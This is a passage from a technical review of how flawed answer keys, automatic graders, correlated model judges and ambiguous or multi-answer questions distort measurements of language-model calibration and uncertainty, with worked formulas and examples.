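Choosing questions because models fail on them also distorts measured calibration, even when the answer key is perfect. Suppose a calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and 80 are right. If the benchmark's makers drop half of the questions it answered correctly, 40 right answers and 20 wrong ones remain. Its accuracy is then 67%, so it looks overconfident by 13 points. The effect is strongest for the models used in the selection, but it extends to any model that tends to fail on the same questions.

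Haas and colleagues filtered questions for difficulty at several steps, often preferring those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. A question that three good models get "wrong" is also more likely than average to have a wrong answer in the key, so filtering for difficulty raises the share of label errors unless someone checks the answers afterwards, as Haas and colleagues did.

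### Using disagreement to find false labels

Having experts check every question is expensive. A cheaper approach is to look first at the questions on which good models disagree with the key. Land and Bikel did this for 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models released between 2023 and 2026. Their method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. The probability that a model with ability $\theta$ matches the key is

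$$P = c + \frac{d - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $b$ is the difficulty of the question and $a$ measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The value $c$ is the success rate of a very weak model, often close to chance, and $d$ is the success rate of an arbitrarily strong one.

Stronger models match the key more often when a question is sound, which puts $d$ close to 1, but they tend to match it less often when the key is false. Land and Bikel therefore fitted the formula to each question twice, once with $d$ fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flagged the question if 0 fitted the answers better. They flagged 874 questions, about 5% of those they could analyse.

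To test the method, Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 to weigh the judgements of several strong models on each item. By this standard, 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the others. Of the 200 most suspicious items, excluding subjective ones, 95% were mislabelled. These figures measure agreement with another AI model, so they don't fully establish that the labels are false. When strong models all choose the same plausible wrong answer, the pattern looks just like a false key. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged items as a list for people to review.

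The share of items flagged varied widely between benchmarks. In multiple-choice versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method flagged 5 of about 1,300 items. In one part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model prefers the better of two replies, it flagged 32%. Many of these errors came from mechanical rules for choosing the reference answer. In another benchmark that compares replies, the reply marked as better for a question about business etiquette in Japan said that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

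Benchmark makers often build a new test from an old one and reuse its answers without checking them. Land and Bikel found errors from GSM8K and from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, in later benchmarks. JudgeBench, for example, takes the answers to its knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, and the method flagged 14 of the 97 it could analyse. Good calibration on two benchmarks is weaker evidence than it seems if one benchmark's answers come from the other, because the same wrong answers may have affected both results.

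Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, also used disagreement to decide what to check, but they separated wrong labels from ambiguous ones. They collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks in which a model must decide whether a document supports a statement. Four models judged each example, and at least one disagreed with the label in 40% of cases. Other models then examined the reasoning behind those verdicts and discarded cases where it looked incomplete or illogical. The researchers checked the remaining 344 examples by hand.

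Reviewers concluded that 117 labels were wrong and 159 examples were ambiguous. In the other 68, the label was right and the models were wrong, even though their reasoning had passed all the automatic checks. The two people who examined each example initially agreed only 52% of the time, so it is difficult to decide whether a label is wrong. Many of the ambiguous examples lacked context or used words with several meanings. In one, a reader had to know that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United.

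Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and split the examples into ClearFacts, which contains the unambiguous ones, and GrayFacts, which contains the 159 ambiguous ones. When ClearFacts was scored with the original labels, a small specialised model called MiniCheck ranked second of nine, ahead of OpenAI's much larger o1. With the corrected labels, it ranked fifth, behind o1. On GrayFacts, scored with the original labels, MiniCheck got 30.9 and o1 got 9.4. These scores are low partly because an example could enter GrayFacts only if a model had disagreed with its label.

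The distinction between wrong labels and ambiguous examples matters for calibration because they need different remedies. An auditor can replace a wrong label and recalculate the score, but a new label for an ambiguous example would be as arbitrary as the old one.

Searching for disagreement between the models and the key misses any error that the models share with the key. Land and Bikel set aside 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer. Most were easy questions with correct keys, but any false label that all the models shared would be among them. In the four-case table for a flawed key, this kind of audit reduces $r$, the true answers marked wrong, but not $s$, the false answers marked right. A key corrected in this way tends to overstate accuracy, so an overconfident model will look better calibrated than it is. HLE-Verified has less of this problem because specialists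 examined questions whether or not the models agreed with the key.

Land and Bikel found that one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with false labels unusually often. Reward models score answers, and developers use the scores to train other models. This one matched the answer key on 78% of the flagged preference items, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developers may have trained it on data that overlapped with the benchmarks, or tuned it too closely to them. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because the training data are not public. A language model that learned an answer key in this way could give false answers with high confidence and still appear well calibrated.

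### Keys that outsiders cannot check

Benchmark makers increasingly keep their questions private to prevent models from learning the answers. Tests with private questions or withheld answers account for 60% of the weight in the latest index from Artificial Analysis. But the audits of HLE, SimpleQA and the fact-checking benchmarks were possible only because outsiders could read the questions and the keys.

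ffrench-Constant and colleagues built ConfidenceBench specifically to measure calibration. The first author wrote all 200 questions without help from a language model, and the team checked the answers itself. They acknowledge that keeping the questions private limits independent auditing.

The few published examples show why someone might want to check the answer key. One question says that a marble is placed in a mug with a hole in the bottom and the mug is then turned upside down on a table, and asks where the marble is. Unless the multiple-choice options settle it, the answer depends on whether the marble fits through the hole. Another question asks for the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Readers would need a photograph from that day to verify the answer.

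The kiosk question is one of 50 meant to be unanswerable without direct access to the facts. On these, the best models usually stated 25% confidence, the chance that a blind guess is right, but they were right much more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count this as underconfidence. The models' guesses may have been better informed than their stated confidence implied, or the wrong options may have been easy to rule out. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the questions.

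With only 200 questions, one false label can matter. The human volunteer's Brier score is just 0.002 worse than those of the two best models. If someone gives a true answer with 95% confidence and the key marks it wrong, the squared difference for that question rises from 0.0025 to 0.9025. This adds 0.0045 to the average, more than twice the gap between the volunteer and the models. (The models' scores vary by more than this from run to run, so the order at the top is uncertain anyway.)

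Publishing part of a benchmark is a reasonable compromise. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi et al., 2025) describes a set of 2,104 factual questions, half public and half private. Outsiders can audit the public half and, if the questions were split at random, estimate how many errors the private half contains. If an audit of all 1,052 public questions found errors in 5%, that estimate would be accurate to within one or two percentage points.

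Benchmark makers who want to keep every question private could still publish a grid showing which models matched the key on each numbered question. The grid would contain neither questions nor answers, so no model could learn the key from it. Land and Bikel's method can flag suspicious labels from the grid alone, and the makers could then recheck them. The method is less accurate with fewer models. When Land and Bikel reduced their panel to 15 models, the number that ConfidenceBench tested, the share of real errors among the 100 most suspicious items fell from 98% to 85%.

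## Deciding whether an answer matches the key

A correct answer can be marked wrong even when the key is right. In the TriviaQA test by Meyer and colleagues, the matching program treated "Hazell" and "James Hazell" as different answers, and did the same with "Dolenz, The Monkees" and "Mickey Dolenz (The Monkees)". Multiple-choice tests mostly avoid this problem because a program only has to compare letters. With free text, a grader has to decide whether two pieces of writing give the same answer, and a wrong decision affects the calibration score in the same way as an error in the key.

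Researchers usually use software to decide whether an answer matches the key. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 91% used an automatic grader. Language models were the most common grader (39% of papers), followed by word-overlap measures (28%), exact or near-exact matching (21%) and similarity of meaning (16%). Some papers used more than one. Only 14 of the 61 papers with automatic graders checked them against human marks.

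### How automatic graders work, and fail

Exact matching accepts an answer only if it is on a list of accepted names, or aliases, ignoring differences such as capital letters and punctuation. For a question about where in Australia the comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from, the key lists Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne. Exact matching rejects "Melbourne", although human annotators accepted it.

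Word-overlap measures give partial credit. ROUGE-L, which dates from 2004, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the key, allowing gaps. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the answer, recall is its length divided by the length of the key, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. If the key is the single word "Paris", a correct answer of $n$ words has a precision of $1/n$ and a recall of 1, so

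$$\text{F1} = \frac{2}{n+1}$$

If the key is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 and fails at the common threshold of 0.5. A wrong answer can score higher. For example, "New Zealand national rugby team" scores 0.8 against the key "New Zealand national cricket team" because four of the five words match.

Embedding similarity uses a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers and measures how closely the two lists align. This can recognise a paraphrase with no words in common. But related answers such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" are also likely to score as similar, so a low threshold accepts wrong answers and a high one rejects correct paraphrases.

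A language model acting as a judge gets the question, the key and the answer, and decides whether the answer is correct. It handles differences in wording much better but can be too literal. For example, a system answered "New Zealand Cricket" when asked which team has the nickname "Black Caps". The judge rejected this because the key named the national team, but human annotators accepted it.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared such graders with human judgements of 384 answers to trivia and search-engine questions. The table shows the average credit each grader gave to incorrect answers and withheld from correct ones.

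| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1% | 82% |
| Word overlap (F1) | 7% | 67% |
| Answer contains the key | 6% | 28% |
| BEM, a small model trained to recognise equivalent answers | 40% | 15% |
| Language model, five-point scale | 7% | 16% |
| Language model, right or wrong | 3% | 20% |

The annotators judged answers against the facts rather than the key, so some of the correct answers that were marked wrong reflect outdated or incomplete keys. Even so, the choice of grader can reverse a finding about calibration. For example, if a model gives a group of answers 50% confidence and half of them are correct, then at the error rates in the table it would look severely overconfident with exact matching (an average mark of 9%), slightly overconfident with the right-or-wrong judge (41%) and underconfident with BEM (62%).

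Exact matching works better when models are asked for short answers, but it can still reject many correct ones. When Feng and colleagues told two models to reply concisely, exact matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers. It accepted none of the 26 wrong answers, so every error lowered the models' apparent accuracy.

### Why answer length distorts a ranking

Researchers also use marks to compare confidence measures, typically by AUROC. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested how much these comparisons depend on the grader. They used seven grading functions to mark answers from four models of about 7 billion parameters on four sets of questions. The ranking of the eight confidence measures they compared changed with the grader.

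Much of the trouble came from the length of the answers. The keys in such question sets are often a word or two long, but the researchers had asked the models for a complete sentence. ROUGE-L's F1 score falls as an answer gets longer. Sequence probability, a common confidence measure, also falls, because it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer and each is below 1.

The following invented example shows what happens when both the grader and the confidence measure penalise longer answers. Each key is one word, and each word is one token. Probability per word is the geometric mean of the word probabilities, which removes the length penalty.

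| Answer | True? | ROUGE-L mark | Sequence probability | Probability per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, 1 word | yes | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| True, 12 words | yes | 0 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| False, 1 word | no | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| False, 12 words | no | 0 | 0.07 | 0.80 |

With correct marks, probability per word has a perfect AUROC of 1 because it ranks both true answers above both false ones. Sequence probability scores 0.75 because it ranks the long true answer below the short false one. ROUGE-L marks only the short true answer as correct. Sequence probability ranks that answer first, so its AUROC rises to 1 under ROUGE-L's marks. Probability per word ranks the long true answer, which ROUGE-L marks wrong, above the short one, so its AUROC falls to 0.67 and sequence probability wrongly appears to be the better measure.

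Santilli and colleagues found that counting the tokens or characters in an answer was competitive with real confidence measures when the grader relied on word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last when language models were the judges.

The same bias can make a calibration score look better than it should. Sequence probability is often too low for long correct answers. If the grader also marks many of those answers wrong, their measured accuracy falls towards their confidence, and the score no longer reflects the underconfidence.

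Grading errors unrelated to confidence do less harm to a ranking. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for marks that flip at random with probability $p$:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1-2p)\,\text{AUROC} + p$$

If half the answers are correct and grading errors flip 10% of the marks at random, an AUROC of 0.90 becomes 0.82 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Both move towards 0.5, but given enough answers they stay in the same order. The order can change when the errors depend on something that also affects confidence, such as answer length.

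### Why model judges did best

To compare graders, Santilli and colleagues had four people check each of 450 answers. They asked them to ignore their own knowledge and decide only whether the answer meant the same as the key, so the comparison tests only the matching step. The two graders that agreed best with people were a large general model with a grading prompt and AlignScore, a much smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent. Their scores also varied least with answer length. Extra words lower word-overlap precision even when they don't change the meaning, but graders that compare meanings have no such built-in penalty.

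ROUGE-L recall also ignores the answer's length, because it divides by the length of the key. But it agreed less well with human judgments, and a model can exploit it by listing several answers that include the right one.

Model judges are the best default for short factual answers, but a judge that agrees well with people doesn't necessarily rank confidence measures reliably. Ilia and Aziz compared seven confidence measures using human marks and a range of automatic graders. Graders with similar accuracy produced different rankings, and poor graders often ranked the best measure fourth to sixth. In one test, even graders they classed as good lowered the best measure's AUROC from 0.92 by an average of 0.11. Random grading errors would explain part of that drop, because they lower high scores the most, but they wouldn't explain the changes in ranking. Researchers who have human marks for a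 sample of answers should therefore check whether the grader produces the same ranking as those marks, as well as how often it agrees with them.

Comparisons by Brier score have the same weakness. In a pilot study, Feng and colleagues used exact-match marks to choose between a model's stated confidence and several adjusted versions of it. On 141 new answers, the chosen versions scored 0.239 better than the original confidence under exact-match marking but 0.103 worse under human marking.

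When exact matching rejects a correct answer, it favours whichever measure gave that answer lower confidence. In one such case, the model had stated 100% confidence, which the adjustment lowered to 72%. With the human mark of 1, the squared errors are 0 for the original confidence and 0.078 for the adjusted confidence. With the incorrect mark of 0 from exact matching, they are 1 and 0.518, so the adjusted confidence appears much better. At a threshold of 80%, the versions chosen using exact matching accepted 57 fewer correct answers per 100 than the original confidence did, while rejecting only eight more wrong ones. In a repeat with new questions, the original confidence still scored better against human marks, but by only 0.017, which could be chance.

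A researcher can also get a more favourable result by choosing the grader. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested this. A measure based on the least likely token in an answer ranked in the top three in 12.5% of cases when they averaged over several model judges, but in 50% when they chose the grader that suited it best.

### What checking by hand turned up

Meyer and colleagues corrected the TriviaQA marks by hand, which raised the accuracy of DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 by four or five points each. DeepSeek Flash then had nine errors in 99 answers and Claude Sonnet 5 had eight. On the corrected marks, their stated confidence had an ECE of 0.029 and 0.048 respectively, so the error from a few wrong marks would have been large compared with the miscalibration.

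The researchers also tested longer text. DeepSeek wrote five short claims about each of 20 people and gave a confidence for each claim. Sonnet then compared the claims with Wikipedia, without seeing the confidences, and labelled each one supported, contradicted or lacking enough evidence. It labelled 20 claims contradicted. When the researchers read those 20, they changed 15 to supported or insufficient evidence, leaving five. The automatic labels had therefore produced four times as many false claims as the final audit.

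These are small samples. With 90 of 99 answers correct, DeepSeek's accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be from about 84% to 95%. The biography test ended with only five contradicted claims, too few to measure calibration on false statements. As on TriviaQA, the researchers rechecked only what the automatic grader had marked as an error, so the audit is good evidence that automatic marks can be badly wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often they are wrong overall.

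### Judges that make the same mistakes

A model judge might score a wrong answer as correct (1) because it would have given the same answer. These shared mistakes inflate measured accuracy and can make an overconfident model look calibrated.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when different companies had built them.

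Kim and colleagues then marked the models against the answers of another model, the judge, instead of the key. The judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A stronger judge gets more of the questions right, but it may also share more of its remaining errors with other strong models.

Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that $n$ correlated ones are worth is

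$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. Ten judges are worth about 3.5 here, which matches the researchers' own figure. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 4.8. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only if the analysis ignored the shared errors.

Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of automatic grader, on tasks marked against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and errors remained correlated when the researchers used each company's more advanced models. The cause is unclear. The judges may have learned the same habits in training, or the human raters may have followed unwritten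 conventions.

A model judge has less need to rely on its own beliefs when its prompt includes the right answer. On 624 answers that Feng and colleagues used for development, a judge with the key wrongly accepted only five and wrongly rejected 66. For short questions with a key, excessive strictness therefore seems a bigger problem than mistakes the judge shares with the model it is grading. Shared mistakes are a greater risk when the judge has to rely on its own knowledge.

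Most of the wrong rejections came from incomplete lists of accepted answers, so Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm that also checks answers against Wikipedia. It searches using only the question, so the answer can't influence which passages it retrieves. A language model then fills in a short form about how the answer relates to the key and the passages, and a program calculates the score. On the 384 answers in the table above, FactForm withheld 8% of the credit due to correct answers, half as much as the best ordinary judge, and gave 7% to wrong ones. In one of its mistakes, it retrieved a loosely worded note on the Beaufort scale and accepted force 9 as a gale when the correct answer was force 8. FactForm's advantage in average error disappeared when the researchers switched its language model from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to GPT-6.1 Terra.

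### Questions whose answers a program can calculate

Another way to avoid grading errors is to use tasks with only one possible answer and have a program calculate it. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) does this with a benchmark called SALT. Its six main tasks are multiplying matrices, computing a Kronecker product (another matrix operation), predicting the output of code, working out which logical statements are true, converting a DNA sequence to its complement, and listing all the words of a certain kind in a passage.

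The answers are long, but a program can split them into small units, such as single matrix entries, and compare each with the correct value as a string. Exact matching works because the task fixes the wording and the model puts its final answer between markers. The program can always generate new problems, so models have no published key to memorise.

SALT compares units by position. If a model leaves out one letter near the start of a DNA sequence, every later letter moves by one place and most of them get a mark of 0, though a reader might count only one mistake. Amit and colleagues also tried realigning the sequences, which changed the results on some tasks, but they kept the stricter rule because they considered it more realistic.

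Across more than 50 models tested on SALT, confidence distinguished correct from incorrect lines fairly well, but often did little better than chance on individual units. Models that reasoned step by step were more accurate and had a lower ECE than similar models that answered directly, but their AUROC was 23% lower. Because SALT's marks are exact, this drop can't be due to longer or differently worded answers confusing the grader, as it might be in a test with ordinary questions. Amit and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to the higher accuracy, with no separate benefit from reasoning.

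Everything a model needs to answer SALT's questions is in the prompt or follows from a rule, so the benchmark doesn't test knowledge of the world. It can show whether confidence falls when a model miscalculates or loses its place, but not whether it falls when the model misremembers a date. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compromises by using multiple-choice and arithmetic questions on scientific subjects. These test knowledge and are easy to mark, but they bring back the risk that the key is wrong.

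Results from SALT also carry over better to mathematics than to general knowledge. Amit and colleagues ranked several confidence measures on SALT and on other tests. When they scored SALT by line, its rankings correlated at about 0.7 with those on AIME, a mathematics competition, but agreed only weakly with those on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice format and the errors in its key may explain part of the gap, but a confidence measure that works well on calculated answers still needs testing on factual questions before anyone relies on it there.

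## Questions without a single correct answer

A program can mark SALT's tasks because each has exactly one correct answer. Many questions people ask have several correct answers, and others have none until the person explains what they meant. AmbigQA, a widely used set of ambiguous questions, comes from a collection of real queries. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) reports that AmbigQA's creators found more than half of those queries ambiguous. For such questions, "the probability that the answer is correct" can have several meanings or none.

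### What "correct" means in each case

"What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" has three correct answers: heat, fuel and oxygen. The probability of being correct is the probability that the model's answer is one of these three. A model that can identify all three should be close to 100% confident in whichever one it gives.

"When was the last time the Giants went to the playoffs?" is underspecified, because it could be about the football team or the baseball team. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, use it as an example of an unclear reference. Other questions leave out something essential ("what's the capital?") or don't say what standard to apply ("the best smartwatches"). The probability of being correct then depends on what the person meant. If $P(i)$ is the probability that they meant reading $i$, an answer $a$ is correct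 with probability

$$P(a \text{ is correct}) = \sum_i P(i)\,P(a \text{ is correct under reading } i)$$

*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?" Most people who ask probably mean the US bill, but some may mean the Canadian or Australian one. If 80% mean the US bill and the model is 99% sure whose face is on it, its confidence in that answer should be about 79%. The right figure would be much lower in Toronto, so an evaluator has to decide who is asking before judging the model's confidence. Some ambiguity makes no difference. Nahum and colleagues point out that the world's tallest building may be the same whether you measure to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, in which case the formula counts the answer as correct under both readings.

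Staliūnaitė and colleagues used a small set of yes/no questions with conflicting evidence, including "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?", for which the answer key accepts both "yes" and "no". The collapse of Roman institutions supports "yes", and the intellectual achievements of the Islamic and Carolingian worlds support "no". Historians could agree on every event and still disagree about whether to call the period dark. A confidence of 70% in "no" might mean that 70% of historians would say no, but that is a prediction about historians rather than about the Middle Ages.

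Other disputes are about facts. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) lists the origin of the universe among questions without a scientific consensus. Presumably some account of it is true, so 70% confidence in an answer has its usual meaning, but nobody can yet check whether the answer is correct.

The question of whether blue is a nicer colour than green has no correct answer, so the probability of answering it correctly is undefined. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline to answer when they should, separates subjective questions from underspecified questions and questions whose answer is unknown. It distinguishes the last two by whether extra detail would make the question answerable, which it would only if the question is underspecified.

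A question can also have a true answer that is lost. Cleopatra ate something on the morning of her tenth birthday, and a model could have good reasons to think bread more likely than oysters. Its confidence is meaningful, but nobody can check its calibration without a record of what she ate. The kiosk question in ConfidenceBench has a checkable answer, so an evaluator can measure calibration on it in the ordinary way. The human volunteer recruited by ffrench-Constant and colleagues got 28% of such questions right, which is about chance.

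### Several correct answers

Suppose a model has learned the fire triangle and, when asked repeatedly to name one of its elements, answers heat, fuel and oxygen equally often. An evaluator who measures confidence by agreement among the answers will assign each one 33% confidence, even though all three are correct. Agreement measures how likely the model is to repeat an answer, which is a reasonable substitute for the probability of being correct when a question has one correct answer, because a model that has learned that answer will keep giving it.

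If the key accepts all three answers, this model looks underconfident by 67 points. If the key lists only oxygen, a third of the answers match and the model looks perfectly calibrated. If the model instead states 100% confidence in each answer, as it should, it looks overconfident by 67 points against the oxygen-only key. The single-answer key therefore gives the model a better calibration score when its confidence is far too low than when its confidence is right.

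*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters. It introduces MACE, a set of 12,000 factual questions about awards, political offices, regions, mathematics, rivers and languages. Each subject has 500 questions with one correct answer, 500 with two, 500 with four and 500 with six. A typical question asks for one person who received a given award between two years. Widening the range of years allows more correct answers without changing the type of question. Most of the facts came from the database Wikidata, and ten experts then removed errors and filled in missing answers.

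The researchers tested 15 ways of measuring confidence on models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT families. The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 70B, in percent. In "self-check", the model judges several times whether its own answer is true.

| | 1 correct answer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Confidence from agreement | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
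| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| Confidence from self-check | 79.3 | 79.3 | 77.0 | 75.5 |

As the number of correct answers per question rose from one to six, accuracy rose by 14 points and agreement fell by 15. With agreement as the measure of confidence, the model went from slightly overconfident to 26 points underconfident. Its stated confidence hardly changed, so its overconfidence by that measure shrank from 47 points to 31 mainly because more of its answers were correct.

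A single-answer key would have reversed the result for agreement. If the key had listed one of the six correct answers at random, the model would have matched it about 10% of the time (61.7 divided by 6) and would have looked overconfident by 26 points instead of underconfident by 26. A real key probably lists the best-known answer, which models also tend to give, so the reversal would usually be smaller.

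Agreement fell more for larger models. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, it dropped by 15 points for Llama 70B but by only 6 for the 8B version. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the larger model having learned more of the correct answers and alternating among them. An evaluator who relied on agreement could mistake this wider knowledge for uncertainty.

One solution is to add up the confidence in the different answers. In an example from the paper, a model is sampled 20 times and names acetaminophen as a headache drug six times, ibuprofen 12 times and something wrong twice. If confidence is the share of samples that agree, acetaminophen gets 30%, but the two correct drugs together get 90%. In normal use there is no answer key to show which shares to add, and adding all of them always gives 100%. Wang and colleagues instead add the token probabilities of the sampled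 answers, on the theory that stray wrong answers have low probabilities and add little to the total.

On the full mixture of questions, this gave an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.75 for agreement, and did no worse on questions that have one answer. The gain is modest, and a better ranking doesn't show that a sum of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right.

Asking for every correct answer avoids much of the problem. For *MAQA*, Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) collected 2,042 questions with several answers each, such as who judged the first season of "Britain's Got Talent". A full list of the judges is in effect a single answer, so a model that has learned it gives the same names each time. Across five models, agreement between repeated answers separated right from wrong about as well on these questions as on single-answer ones (average AUROC 0.78 versus 0.79). The highest token probability fell as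 the number of correct answers grew, but the sum of the five highest stayed roughly constant, which supports the idea of adding probabilities.

### Wikipedia as the reference

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, set a more demanding standard: a model's probabilities should match a reference distribution over the correct answers. They took questions from MAQA and AmbigQA and reworded them to ask for one answer. For each correct answer, they searched English Wikipedia for short passages containing the answer and a keyword from the question. A language model then checked whether each passage actually stated the fact.

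Each answer's reference probability was its share of the supporting passages. For the question about the fire triangle, 31 passages supported heat, 32 fuel and 25 oxygen, which gives 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", 188 passages supported Elsa and 91 supported Anna, which gives 0.67 and 0.33. The researchers dropped questions where a correct answer had no supporting passage, which left 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

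They estimated the model's own distribution by sampling 30 answers and grouping those with the same meaning. If $p^*$ is the reference distribution and $p$ the model's, the total uncertainty is the cross-entropy between them, which splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p(y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p^*(y)}_{\text{entropy of the reference}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p^*(y)\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

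The entropy measures how spread out the reference is. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and further training can't reduce it. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the model is from the reference, and here it represents epistemic uncertainty, the part due to what the model hasn't learned. With one correct answer, the entropy is zero and the KL divergence is $-\log p(\text{correct answer})$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that answer.

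Tomov and colleagues then tested whether common measures of uncertainty predict the KL divergence. One such measure, semantic entropy, is high when a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. They scored each measure by concordance, the probability that it ranks two questions in the same order as their KL divergences, where 0.5 is chance. For the base version of Gemma 3 12B, semantic entropy scored 0.91 on TriviaQA, which they treated as having one answer per question. On the new questions, it scored 0.55 for MAQA and 0.66 for AmbigQA. Disagreement among three different models scored 0.85 on TriviaQA, 0.51 on the new MAQA questions and 0.58 on the new AmbigQA questions.

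They also prove that no formula based only on the model's output distribution can solve the problem. Suppose a model gives three answers a probability of one third each. If the reference does the same, the KL divergence is zero. If only one answer is correct, the divergence is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The model's output is identical in both cases, so any formula based only on that output gives the same result for both. The proof doesn't depend on Wikipedia, and the same reasoning applies to correctness, since the model is right every time in the first case and a third of the time in the second.

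### Is Elsa more correct than Anna?

The argument for using text as the reference is that models learn from it. Earlier studies cited by Tomov and colleagues found that models do better on facts that often appear together, and that their output probabilities correlate with how often the facts do so. In theory, an ideal model with unlimited data would reproduce the distribution of its training text, so the researchers argue that the reference should come from that text. Training data are usually secret, so they use Wikipedia instead. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions. But the researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach the distribution of their training text as their data grow.

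This is a reasonable way to predict what a model will say, but it doesn't measure correctness. Elsa and Anna are both correct, and appearing in 188 passages to Anna's 91 doesn't make Elsa twice as correct. The table applies the KL formula to four invented models, one of which often names Olaf, the film's snowman.

| The model's answers | Share correct | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Elsa 67%, Anna 33% | 100% | 0.00 |
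| Elsa 50%, Anna 50% | 100% | 0.06 |
| Elsa 40%, Anna 20%, Olaf 40% | 60% | 0.51 |
| Elsa 100% | 100% | 0.87 |

The model that always answers "Elsa" is never wrong, but it gets the worst score. The model that answers with a snowman 40% of the time does better because it gives the two princesses in roughly Wikipedia's proportions. Tomov and colleagues assign a probability of 1% to any correct answer that doesn't appear in the samples, since zero would make the divergence infinite. That 1% is arbitrary, and using 0.1% instead would raise the figure of 0.87 to 1.62.

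This affects their comparison of real models. Post-trained models usually gave the same answer every time, and Tomov and colleagues report that this made them perform substantially worse than base models. That is true by their measure, but the KL divergence penalises a model for repeating a correct answer, even though a person who asks for one princess needs only one.

The choice of reference may also explain part of the fall to near chance. When Wang and colleagues accepted any correct answer, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell only from 0.79 on single-answer questions to 0.73 on the full mixture. They used different questions and a different model, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that semantic entropy detects wrong answers better than it detects departures from Wikipedia's proportions.

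Frequency could mislead more seriously in medicine. Tomov and colleagues introduce the subject by asking which drug to take for type 2 diabetes, a question with several plausible answers. The right choice depends on the patient, and counting the passages that mention metformin doesn't give the probability that it suits a particular patient.

### Confident answers to unclear questions

Questions with several correct answers make a model look too uncertain. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Don't You Know?* that underspecified questions tend to make a model look too confident. They used 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single answer, one that accepts any of several answers, and one that lacks a detail needed to answer it. GPT-5 wrote these versions from questions in MAQA, and people checked and corrected them.

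The researchers tested five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, with 16 measures of uncertainty. When a question was unclear, the models almost never asked what it meant. They chose one reading and answered with apparent confidence. The measures generally showed less uncertainty on unclear questions than on clear questions the models got wrong.

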